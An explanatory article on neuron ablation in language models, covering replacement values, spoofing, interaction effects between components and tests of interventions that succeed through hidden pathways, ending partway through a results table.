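# Neuron ablation: locating behaviours in neural networks by removing parts, and how damaged output misleads

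## What neuron ablation is and what a claim about location says

Neuron ablation is a method for studying trained artificial neural networks. A researcher switches off chosen neurons, the small numerical units in the network's layers, and compares the network's behaviour before and after. If one behaviour fails, the researcher may infer that those neurons produce it. Both this inference and its main difficulty come from the study of brain injuries. The difficulty is that a damaged network or brain can fail at a task because it has lost the machinery for that task, or because the damage has disrupted the whole system.

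Given the words "Diagnostic services play an", Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, assigns a probability of 0.75 to "essential" as the next word. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) set a handful of neurons to zero, and the top prediction became "crucial", at 0.33. The new word still fits the meaning of the sentence but doesn't match the article "an". Six neurons in six different layers account for most of this effect. An automated search found them by looking across ten million prompts for neurons that repeatedly influence predictions together.

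The ablation appears to have removed a mechanism and left the rest of the model working. The researchers needed several more interventions to support that conclusion, and understanding them takes some knowledge of how such a model works.

### The parts of a transformer

Llama, like most current language models, is a transformer. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and altering parts of language models, each layer performs two additions, lightly simplified here:

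$x_{mid} = x_l + attn(x_l)$

$x_{l+1} = x_{mid} + mlp(x_{mid})$

The running vector $x$ is called the residual stream. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the vector at the top of the stack is the original token vector plus the output of every block below. It therefore makes sense to ask what happens when we remove one term of the sum.

The attention block consists of several heads, each of which computes weights over the current token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Attention is the only way one token's vector can affect another's. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) works on each position separately and contains most of the neurons that people ablate. Neuron $j$ has a vector of incoming weights $k_j$ and a vector of outgoing weights $v_j$. Its activation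 is $s_j = \sigma(x \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the block's output is the sum of $s_j v_j$ over all its neurons. Llama computes $s_j$ with an extra multiplication, a "gate", but the output is the same kind of sum. Each Llama layer has 14,336 neurons, and the whole model has about 459,000.

Some papers use "neuron" for something other than these units. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) counts 9,216 neurons in BERT, an older language model. That figure matches 12 layers times the 768 coordinates of BERT's residual stream, whereas the base version of BERT has 36,864 MLP units.

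Before a block uses the residual stream, the model normalises it, which means rescaling the vector to a standard size. Removing one component's contribution therefore changes the scale of all the others. Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0, 0) and the model divides by the root mean square of the entries, here 2.5. The next block receives (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). If we ablate the component that contributed the 4, the stream becomes (3, 0, 0, 0), its root mean square falls to 1.5, and the next block receives (2, 0, 0, 0). The first coordinate has risen from 1.2 to 2, although the ablation removed only the second. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations for simplicity, as much of the field does.

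After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write text, it picks one token, appends it to the input and runs again, so an altered choice becomes part of the next input. Shilov and colleagues ablated neurons at the last position only and measured a single prediction, so their results don't show how the model would continue after "an crucial".

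### Zeroing a neuron, a row of weights or a layer

The mildest intervention sets a neuron's activation $s_j$ to zero. This removes the term $s_j v_j$ from the sum but leaves the weights unchanged, and the researcher can confine the change to one token and undo it on the next run. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis (2024) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta's older OPT family, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Zeroing one of these neurons on ordinary text changes nothing, because its activation is already zero. For other neurons, zero may be an unusual value, and the choice of replacement value can then alter the result.

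The effect of zeroing a row of weights depends on which matrix the row is in. In the layout that Zhang and colleagues use, a row of the MLP's output matrix holds one neuron's outgoing weights, so zeroing it has the same effect as setting that neuron's activation to zero at every position. A row of the input matrix holds the weights from one coordinate of the residual stream to every neuron in the layer, so zeroing it removes that coordinate from the input of all 14,336 neurons.

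Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged weights more diffusely. They chose one of the seven weight matrices in one layer, zeroed each of its weights with a fixed probability of 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and left the rest unchanged. At intermediate settings, this removes no neuron cleanly but slightly alters a great many. At 100% on the MLP's output matrix, the whole MLP block contributes nothing.

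That last setting removes the MLP's part of a layer while the residual stream passes through, so $x_{l+1}$ equals $x_{mid}$. If the researcher drops the attention block as well, $x_{l+1}$ equals $x_l$. Either change removes far less than zeroing the residual stream at that depth, which would also delete the work of every earlier layer. Removing a block can even improve accuracy. *PragWorld* (2025), a benchmark of how well models keep track of a conversation, includes an experiment that zeroes one MLP block at a time in Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5. Accuracy fell without the blocks in layers 2, 9 and 16, and rose without those in layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31. The paper interprets the second group as harmful layers that hold spurious signals or shortcuts, but that is not the only possible explanation.

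### Measuring the damage

The commonest measure of general damage to a language model is perplexity. The researcher takes a fixed text, records the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each actual token, and computes

$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln p_i\right)$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

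Because perplexity is an average over tokens, two ablations can raise it by the same amount while damaging a model in different ways. If the intact model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. An ablation that cuts one of the 0.5s to 0.005 and leaves the other three probabilities alone raises the perplexity to about 8.94. An ablation that divides all four probabilities by about 3.16 has the same effect on perplexity, but it makes the model worse at every token rather than much worse at one.

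A rise in perplexity does not show what went wrong, and task scores can change independently of it. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports that zeroing neurons linked to particular languages raised perplexity significantly without a corresponding drop in task performance. It attributes this to zero not necessarily being a true "off" value for these neurons. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) studies how well a model's internal states predict human brain activity. Removing a core set of parameters weakened the prediction, but it also raised perplexity so much that general damage to the model could account for part of the decline. The paper proposes comparing ablations that damage overall language modelling equally but remove different parameters.

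Shilov and colleagues used a finer measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after an ablation. It is zero when the ablation changes none of them. If the intact model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.05 means the ablated model still gives that token a probability of about 95%, and a divergence of 5 means it gives less than 1%.

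### Necessity, sufficiency, specificity

"The behaviour lives in these neurons" bundles together three claims, and they need different experiments.

Ablation directly tests necessity, the claim that the behaviour fails without the part. On 8,000 sampled prompts ending in the article "an", removing the six Llama neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

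A failure under ablation is weak evidence, though, if the model fails at everything. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that LLaMA3-8B produced gibberish after the removal of 1,000 neurons that the paper labels Type-1. A model in that state can't write Italian, do arithmetic or make small talk, so by the ablation test alone those neurons are necessary for all three. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) define necessity in a way that corrects for this. They ablate the chosen parts and, separately, a random set of the same size and mix of component types. They then measure necessity as the extra accuracy lost by ablating the chosen parts rather than the random set, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

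Neurons can take part in a behaviour even when removing them has little effect on it. The BERT study mentioned above used a simple classifier trained on BERT's internal values to select between 53 and 92 neurons for telling AI-written text from human writing. Replacing those neurons with their average values lowered the full classifier's accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators, compared with 0.00 to 0.06 for random neurons. For the sixth, accuracy fell by about 1.06 points. The paper attributes the small losses to thousands of other neurons that carry much the same information.

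Sufficiency is the claim that the part alone supports the behaviour. The experiment that tests it is the reverse of the previous one, keeping the part and removing the rest. The table below gives the results for the "an" neurons. The four extra neurons in the table rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, whatever the subject.

| Intervention in the six layers, at the last token | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the probability of the original top word |
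|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove every MLP neuron except the four extra ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four extra ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons account for nearly all of these MLP blocks' contribution to the prediction. "Alone" applies only within these blocks, since every attention head and the other 26 layers ran as usual. The middle row shows that the six layers matter to the prediction. If they didn't, any set of neurons would have seemed sufficient.

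The first two rows also show that removing six neurons disturbed the typical prediction more than removing nearly all 86,016, including those six. Most likely, the remaining neurons push the prediction towards the wrong words once the six are missing, which would mean that part of an ablation's effect comes from components that are still running.

Specificity means that other abilities survive the ablation and that removing other parts does not cause the same failure. Neither condition follows from the first two claims. Li and Subramani measured the second condition in five models on six tasks, ranging from addition to school science questions. For each task, they collected the parts that a scoring method ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They then compared the loss from ablating the task's own parts with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' parts. When the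 parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating the task's own parts caused a loss 0.7 percentage points larger under one scoring method and 5.4 points larger under another. When the parts were single MLP neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

The heads and blocks had passed the necessity test on most of the tasks. But they were necessary for addition much as a power supply is, so their necessity does little to locate addition. Single neurons were much better for locating tasks, except that removing the neurons selected for identifying the recipient in a sentence did not reduce accuracy on that task. Addition also gave the clearest result among the larger parts. Ablating components that were in its set but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

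The evidence that the "an" neurons are specific is good but indirect. The wider group that includes the six passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of those ended in "an". That count leaves out prompts where removal did damage but the group was not sufficient, so the 99.7% does not measure harm to other behaviour.

Even a clean pattern of selective failure can mislead about what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip of an early games console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three test games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors seemed necessary only for Donkey Kong. But they implement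 simple operations such as addition, which the three games use differently, so none of them is dedicated to Donkey Kong. A part's specificity is always relative to the behaviours the researcher tested.

Ablating one part and measuring one behaviour therefore gives only provisional evidence about whether the part is necessary for that behaviour. Testing specificity requires measuring how the same ablation affects other tasks, and also ablating other parts. Testing sufficiency requires the inverse ablation, which removes everything except the part.

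### The lesion analogy and graceful degradation

The reasoning is two centuries old. In 1822 the French Academy of Sciences heard a report on the experiments of Pierre Flourens, who removed parts of animals' brains and watched what the animals could no longer do. Without the cerebellum, they lost coordination and balance. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that Flourens concluded that cognitive functions are spread throughout the cerebrum. The best-known argument for the opposite view came in the 1860s from Paul Broca, whose patient "Tan" had lost the ability to speak and had damage in the left frontal lobe. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* notes Pierre Marie's later objection that the damage to Tan's left hemisphere was too extensive to support such a precise location. Neurologists also learned that an injury disturbs distant, apparently intact regions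 that had depended on the injured one. The psychologist Richard Gregory, in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a recording from 2006, compares this to a radio that howls after someone removes a component. The howl doesn't show that the component was a howl suppressor, because removing it changed the system in which every remaining part works.

Artificial networks remove some of these obstacles. A researcher can choose the exact neurons, restore them perfectly and repeat the test on thousands of inputs, and the network does not heal between tests. Gregory's objection still applies. Connectionist researchers were lesioning small networks by the early 1990s. Roll and colleagues recount that Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice reproduced reading errors like those of deep dyslexia in 1991. Two years later, David Plaut and Shallice showed that damage to a network without separate modules can produce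 crossed deficits, in which one injury impairs a first ability more than a second and another injury does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as especially strong evidence for separate functions. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their own results as a stress test of the model rather than as evidence of what each component normally does.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He said the method requires a system that degrades gracefully, meaning that it still works, but less well, when a part is removed. Otherwise there is no remaining behaviour to compare. The games chip fails this condition, since removing any one of 44% of its transistors breaks every game. Language models often degrade so little that the damage is hard to detect.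 When Roll and colleagues moved from models of about one billion parameters to one of seven billion, damage to a single layer no longer produced any symptom that their test could detect. The "an" neurons also compensate for each other, so testing them one at a time would have missed their effect. With the other MLP neurons in their layers already switched off, apart from the four extra ones, removing any one of the six left the divergence at 0.06 or 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. But in another group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing just one raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

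## What removing a value measures: the formal analysis

The jump from 0.05 to 7.37 in the name-copying group shows that zeroing one neuron changed the prediction a great deal, but not why. Later layers may have depended on what the neuron computed, or the zero that replaced its activation may have given them false information. False information can do more harm than missing information. For example, a thermostat whose sensor is stuck at 0°C will run the heating all summer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these two kinds of damage and derive a replacement value that minimises the damage from false information.

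### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson start from the question behind most ablations: how well could the model have done on a task without this component? The component, $A$, can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Its value on an input $x$ is $A(x)$, and the model's output is $M(x)$. If the researcher sets the component to some other value $a$ and lets everything after it run as usual, the output becomes $M_A(x, a)$. The ablation loss gap is

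$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))\right]$

where the average runs over inputs $X$ from the task, and $L$ measures how far apart two outputs are. For language models, $L$ is the KL divergence. The full definition also subtracts the intact model's own loss, but that is zero, because the intact model's output doesn't differ from itself.

The gap compares the ablated model's output with the intact model's, not with the right answers. The MLP blocks whose removal made Phi-3.5 more accurate would still show a positive gap, because removing them changed the model's answers.

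Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Zero and mean ablation qualify because they insert a constant, and resample ablation does because it takes the value from an unrelated input. Adding random noise to the original value is only a partial ablation, since some of the signal remains. Copying the value from an edited version of the same prompt, such as one with different names, is also partial because the two prompts share most of their words.

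Total ablation stops all information about the input from passing through the component, but later layers still receive a value and process it as they would any other. Li and Janson call the loss of useful information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". A spoofed value may make the model treat one input as if it were another. It may also conflict with the values of other components and put later layers into a state that never arose in training.

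One example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 50%, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's value from the other input instead makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, and the divergence is infinite.

We can compare the usual replacement values using a slightly less certain classifier. Suppose the two inputs are equally common, and the component is 0 on the first and 9.2 on the second. The probability of the second label rises smoothly from 1% when the component is 0 to 50% at 4.6 and 99% at 9.2.

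| Replacement | Effect on the classifier | Ablation loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Treats every input as the first | 2.25 |
| Value from a random input | Treats each input as the first or the second, at random | 2.25 |
| Mean (4.6) | Gives each label 50% | 0.64 |

All three replacements remove the same information, so the extra 1.61 in the first two rows comes from spoofing. Zero ablation also makes the component's role look more specific than it is. Zero signals the first label in this classifier, so zero ablation leaves performance on the first input perfect and ruins it on the second. The component therefore appears to produce only the second label, although the classifier depends on it equally for both.

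### The constant that does the least damage

Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant $a^*$ that gives the smallest gap. If $g(a)$ is the average loss when the component is fixed at $a$, then

$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\left[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))\right]$

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can do less damage. Take any rival method, and let $R$ be the value it inserts. $R$ may be random, but it must be independent of the input. Suppose that $R$ happens to equal $a$. Because of the independence, knowing this tells us nothing about which input the model is processing, so the expected loss is just $g(a)$. The rival's gap is the average of these losses over all the values that $R$ can take:

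$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[g(R)] \geq g(a^*) = \Delta_{opt}$

The inequality holds because an average can't be lower than the smallest number being averaged. The proof requires the replacement value to be independent of the input. Otherwise, a method could put the original value back and achieve a gap of zero, which could make the inequality false.

The theorem lets researchers subtract the optimal gap, which is the damage done by the optimal constant, from the damage done by zero ablation. Neither constant carries information about the input, so missing information can't explain the difference. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess damage to spoofing, and in their experiments the excess was typically much larger than the optimal gap.

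The mean is the best constant if the rest of the model is linear in the component and the loss is squared distance. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. For example, a neuron's value might always be −3 or +3, equally often, and later layers might use only its square. The square is always 9, so the neuron carries no information for those layers, and fixing it at 3 does no damage. But its mean is 0, so mean ablation gives later layers a square of 0, which never occurs in the intact model. Any resulting damage is due to spoofing.

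No formula gives $a^*$ for a real model. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, so they only approximate the minimum in the theorem. A small gap is therefore more informative than a large one. If some constant leaves the predictions intact, the model can do the task without the component's information, however the researcher found that constant. A large gap may mean that the model needs the information, that the search stopped too early, or that no harmless constant exists.

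Li and Janson acknowledge this last possibility. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, every value it could take may point to some particular input. One remedy would be to train the model with dropout, which switches off random units during training, so that later layers come to treat zero as an absence of information. But retraining changes the model under study. Dropout also favours spreading each computation over many units, which makes behaviours harder to locate.

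Optimal ablation can also understate a component's role. The researcher chooses the constant to preserve performance, and it may do this by activating a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. That seems too strong, since *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) collects evidence that redundancy is very common in trained networks. For example, engineers can prune many networks without significant loss of performance.

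The optimal constant is also specific to a task. A value that does not harm a model's addition might ruin its French, so a small gap on addition does not rule out collapse on other tasks. The theorem determines only which replacement value to use. Li and Janson say that "importance" still lacks an exact definition, because there are many ways to combine a component's effects into one number. This difficulty arises even when a behaviour depends on only two neurons.

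### Two neurons and one behaviour

Suppose a behaviour scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, and depends on two neurons. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the neurons can combine, named after parts of electronic circuits. In an OR gate, either neuron is enough. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both. In an ADDER, each neuron contributes separately, and we can set each contribution at one half.

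| Arrangement | Loss from removing the first | Loss from removing the second | Sum of the single losses | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The single losses add up to the joint loss only for the ADDER. A researcher who removes the neurons of an OR pair one at a time will see no effect, even though the behaviour depends entirely on that pair. With an AND pair, each neuron seems to account for the whole behaviour. The "an" neurons in Llama behave much like an OR gate with six inputs, at least while most of the other neurons in their layers are off.

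Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination, which means that an effect has several causes, each sufficient by itself. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that any method that changes one component at a time systematically misses such causes.

The reverse experiment, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), reveals the OR pair. It starts from a run in which both inputs are corrupted and restores one of them. Restoring either neuron brings the behaviour back in an OR gate but does nothing in an AND gate, because the other neuron is still corrupted. Chen and colleagues combine the two experiments. A connection that matters only when they corrupt it belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only when they restore it points to an OR gate, and one that matters in both experiments belongs to an ADDER.

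The gates also complicate the tests of necessity and sufficiency. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest set of connections that reproduces a behaviour includes only one input to each OR gate, so a set can pass the sufficiency test while leaving out every backup. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour includes only one input to each AND gate, so a set can pass the ablation test while leaving out other inputs that the behaviour needs.

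One way to make single scores add up is to average each neuron's effect over all possible orders of removal. This average is the neuron's Shapley value, which comes from the theory of dividing winnings among players. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes a version called Neuron Shapley that uses zero ablation. In an OR pair, removing the first neuron has no effect and removing the second has an effect of 1, so each neuron averages 0.5. In an AND pair, removing the first has an effect of 1 and removing the second has none, so the average is again 0.5. The scores now sum to 1 in every row of the table, but they are also identical in every row, so they don't show whether removing just one neuron would have any effect.

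*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for any number of components. The joint effect of removing a set equals the sum of the effects of removing each component alone, plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. For the two neurons in the table, the one interaction term is +1 for OR, −1 for AND and 0 for the ADDER. With 26 components, the formula has about 67 million interaction terms, so measuring each component separately leaves nearly all of its terms unknown.

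GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "John" when given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to a now well-known circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of various heads with the outputs those heads produced on a similar prompt containing three different names. They then measured the fall in the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

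Replacing the 26 heads lowered the difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads explain the discrepancy. Replacing them in the intact model lowered the difference by 1.44, so they normally help. Replacing them after the 26 had been replaced raised the difference by 1.08, so by then they were shifting the model's output towards the wrong name. The neurons left running after the removal of the "an" neurons probably had a similar effect.

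The interactions also affect the scores of individual heads. One head scored 0.29 and ranked twelfth when Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted it in a normal run. When they restored the same head in a corrupted run, it scored 2.58 and ranked first. A list of the most important components can therefore depend on which experiment produced it.

Some heads take over when others fail, a form of self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single deletion can't show whether a backup head switches on or responds in proportion to the change in its input, because zero, mean and resample ablation each test only one size of change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model disappears if the later computation is linear, apart from a constant, over the range of the change. Otherwise, the interaction's maximum size grows with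 the distance between the original value and the replacement.

### Normal values in abnormal combinations

A replacement value can be typical for its neuron and still not fit the values of the other neurons. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely. Nearly any replacement therefore produces a combination of values the model never reaches by itself.

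Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for patching, which copies part of the model's internal state on one input into its state on another. Take a layer with two neurons and plot their two values as a point. Suppose that the natural states for one class of input fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Two of the states on its edge are

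$c + (r, 0) \quad \text{and} \quad c + (0, r)$

Now take the first coordinate from the first state and the second coordinate from the second. The result is $c + (r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41r$

The new state lies outside the disc, although the model produces each of its coordinates on natural inputs. Many other mixtures stay inside. The proof shows that some pairs of natural states give an unnatural mixture, so a researcher who patches enough pairs will eventually create one.

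In an appendix, Grant and colleagues show that among convex shapes, meaning those without dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes guarantee that swapping coordinates between points never produces a point outside the shape. Swapping one coordinate at a time can produce any combination of the values that the neurons take individually. The shape must therefore contain all these combinations, and a convex shape that does is a box. In a box, each neuron's range doesn't depend on the values of the others, whereas Li and Janson describe real layers in which it does.

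The same geometry applies to zero and mean ablation. If the disc has its centre at (5, 5) and a radius of 1, zeroing the first neuron moves the state to at least 5 units from the centre. Setting that neuron to its mean of 5 keeps the state inside the disc. But mean ablation can also produce a state that never otherwise occurs. If two neurons always have equal values between 0 and 10, with a mean of 5, replacing the first with its mean turns (10, 10) into (5, 10).

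Grant and colleagues call such departures divergence, and regard only some of it as a problem. Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next step multiplies the state $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and a change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the change has no effect on that step. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after an intervention.

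They construct a small network to show how this can happen. Its state has four numbers, which feed three hidden units, and the network chooses class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. The third unit computes

$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$

The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn a B state into an A state, the researcher adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network switches its answer to class A. However, the two units that normally signal class A output 0, and the entire score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which outputs 0 on all four natural states. The intervention therefore gives the expected answer through a computation that the network never performs on natural inputs.

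Zeroing can activate the same unit. The third number, $h_3$, is 1 in all four natural states, so it carries no information about the class. Zeroing it in the state (1, 0, 1, 0) raises the third unit's output from 0 to 1 and the score for class A from 0.25 to 1.25. Optimal ablation would leave $h_3$ at 1, giving a gap of zero.

The consequences may not appear on the prompts the researcher tests. Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context signal to their network. When the context signal is weak, the network still chooses class A after the intervention. A somewhat stronger signal now makes it choose the third class, although the same signal would not change the choice in any natural state. To rule out such dormant changes, a researcher would have to test every possible context.

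Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that changing a certain state can control the output, it may not matter which pathway produces the effect, but it matters a great deal if the claim is about how the model normally produces the behaviour. Grant and colleagues offer no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones. An obvious candidate is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural ones and to distrust the results when the distance is large.

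### A test with planted pathways

Liu and Chen tested that idea in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026). In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeed through a hidden pathway, so they planted their own pathways in four language models with up to about seven billion parameters: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Each planted unit reads one direction in the input to a later layer. It activates only if the value in that direction passes a threshold, which Liu and Chen set just above the highest value on any of their test prompts. The units were therefore inactive on all of those prompts, and the models' decisions didn't change. An intervention that pushed a later layer past its usual range could activate the units.

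The prompts tested whether a verb agrees with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are") and whether a pronoun has the right gender ("The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he"). Each prompt had a partner that called for the other answer. Liu and Chen altered the model's state on one prompt, for example by copying in its partner's state or by adding a class difference like the one in the small network above. An intervention counted as a success if the model gave the partner's answer. They then switched off the planted units. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway type.

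Three of the four types of pathway push individual neurons outside their normal range. The fourth spreads its influence over 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its normal range, so only their combination is abnormal.

Liu and Chen compared several scores for identifying wrong-mechanism successes. They rated each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect score. The table gives the range of averages across models and tasks.

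| Score | Pathway pushes single neurons out of range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between neurons | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of clamping later neurons to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
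| The same, after first moving later activity towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first two distances did not reveal the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, both scored below 0.5 for every model and every type of pathway, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to activate a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one. Mahalanobis distance did well in some settings and worse than chance in others.

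Distance was more useful when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and asked which decisions depended mostly on a planted pathway. The first two measures then scored between 0.53 and 0.84. But researchers usually draw their conclusions from successful interventions, and among those a small distance was no reason to trust the result more.

The clamping test checks whether a decision made after the intervention depends on abnormal activity in later neurons. Liu and Chen recorded each later neuron's range of activity on natural prompts with the same answer, then repeated the intervention while holding every later neuron within its range. If the decision depended on abnormal activity, much of the model's preference for its answer should disappear. The test worked well when single neurons left their range, but this result is partly guaranteed by the setup, because for one type of pathway,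 clamping does almost the same thing as switching off the planted units, which is how Liu and Chen determined the correct label. They treat the three easier types as a check that the method works at all.

The fourth type is the more informative test, and clamping often failed it. Moving later activity towards natural combinations beforehand helped in most of the larger models, but no score was reliably better than chance on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

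Planted pathways can test what a detector finds, but they don't measure how common such pathways are naturally. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. That is encouraging, but when planted pathways stayed within the normal range, the same check caught at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes, so it would have missed nearly all natural pathways of that kind.

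Liu and Chen also tested distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction in the model's state that changes the answer when patched. On the pronoun task, when they ran this search on models with one of the three easier types of pathway, 81–100% of its successes relied mostly on the planted units. Optimal ablation also uses gradient descent to find a value that produces a desired output, so this result makes it harder to dismiss the worry that an optimised constant may preserve a behaviour through a mechanism the intact model doesn't use. However, Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation, and a single constant gives the search less freedom than a direction that carries a different value for each input.

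Liu and Chen tested patching, not zeroing, and studied interventions that produced a specific new answer rather than ones that made a behaviour disappear. Their detection scores and percentages therefore don't transfer to neuron ablation, but the same problem of inference applies. The output after an intervention reflects everything the later layers did with the altered state, including things they never do otherwise. This can happen even when the replacement value is close to normal.

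A version of the clamping test could be useful for ablation. After removing a neuron, a researcher could hold the later neurons within their natural ranges and see whether the lost behaviour returns. If it does, abnormal activity in those neurons probably caused at least part of the failure. If it doesn't, the model may have lost information it needs, or the later neurons may be in an abnormal combination of individually normal values.

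## Experiments that change only the replacement value

Zero and mean ablation remove the same information about the current input, so if a behaviour fails under one but survives the other, losing that information can't explain the failure. Researchers can learn something about why the behaviour failed by ablating the same component with several different values.

Li and Janson varied only the replacement value for each of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task about Mary and John. They compared zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation with two methods that use an altered prompt, in which random names replace the original ones. Counterfactual ablation copies the component's value from the altered prompt, and counterfactual mean ablation uses the average over many altered prompts.

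Li and Janson pooled the later token positions when computing the averages. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so a separate average there could reveal which prompt the model was processing.

| Replacement | Average ablation loss gap | Median share of the gap that remains under optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
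| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

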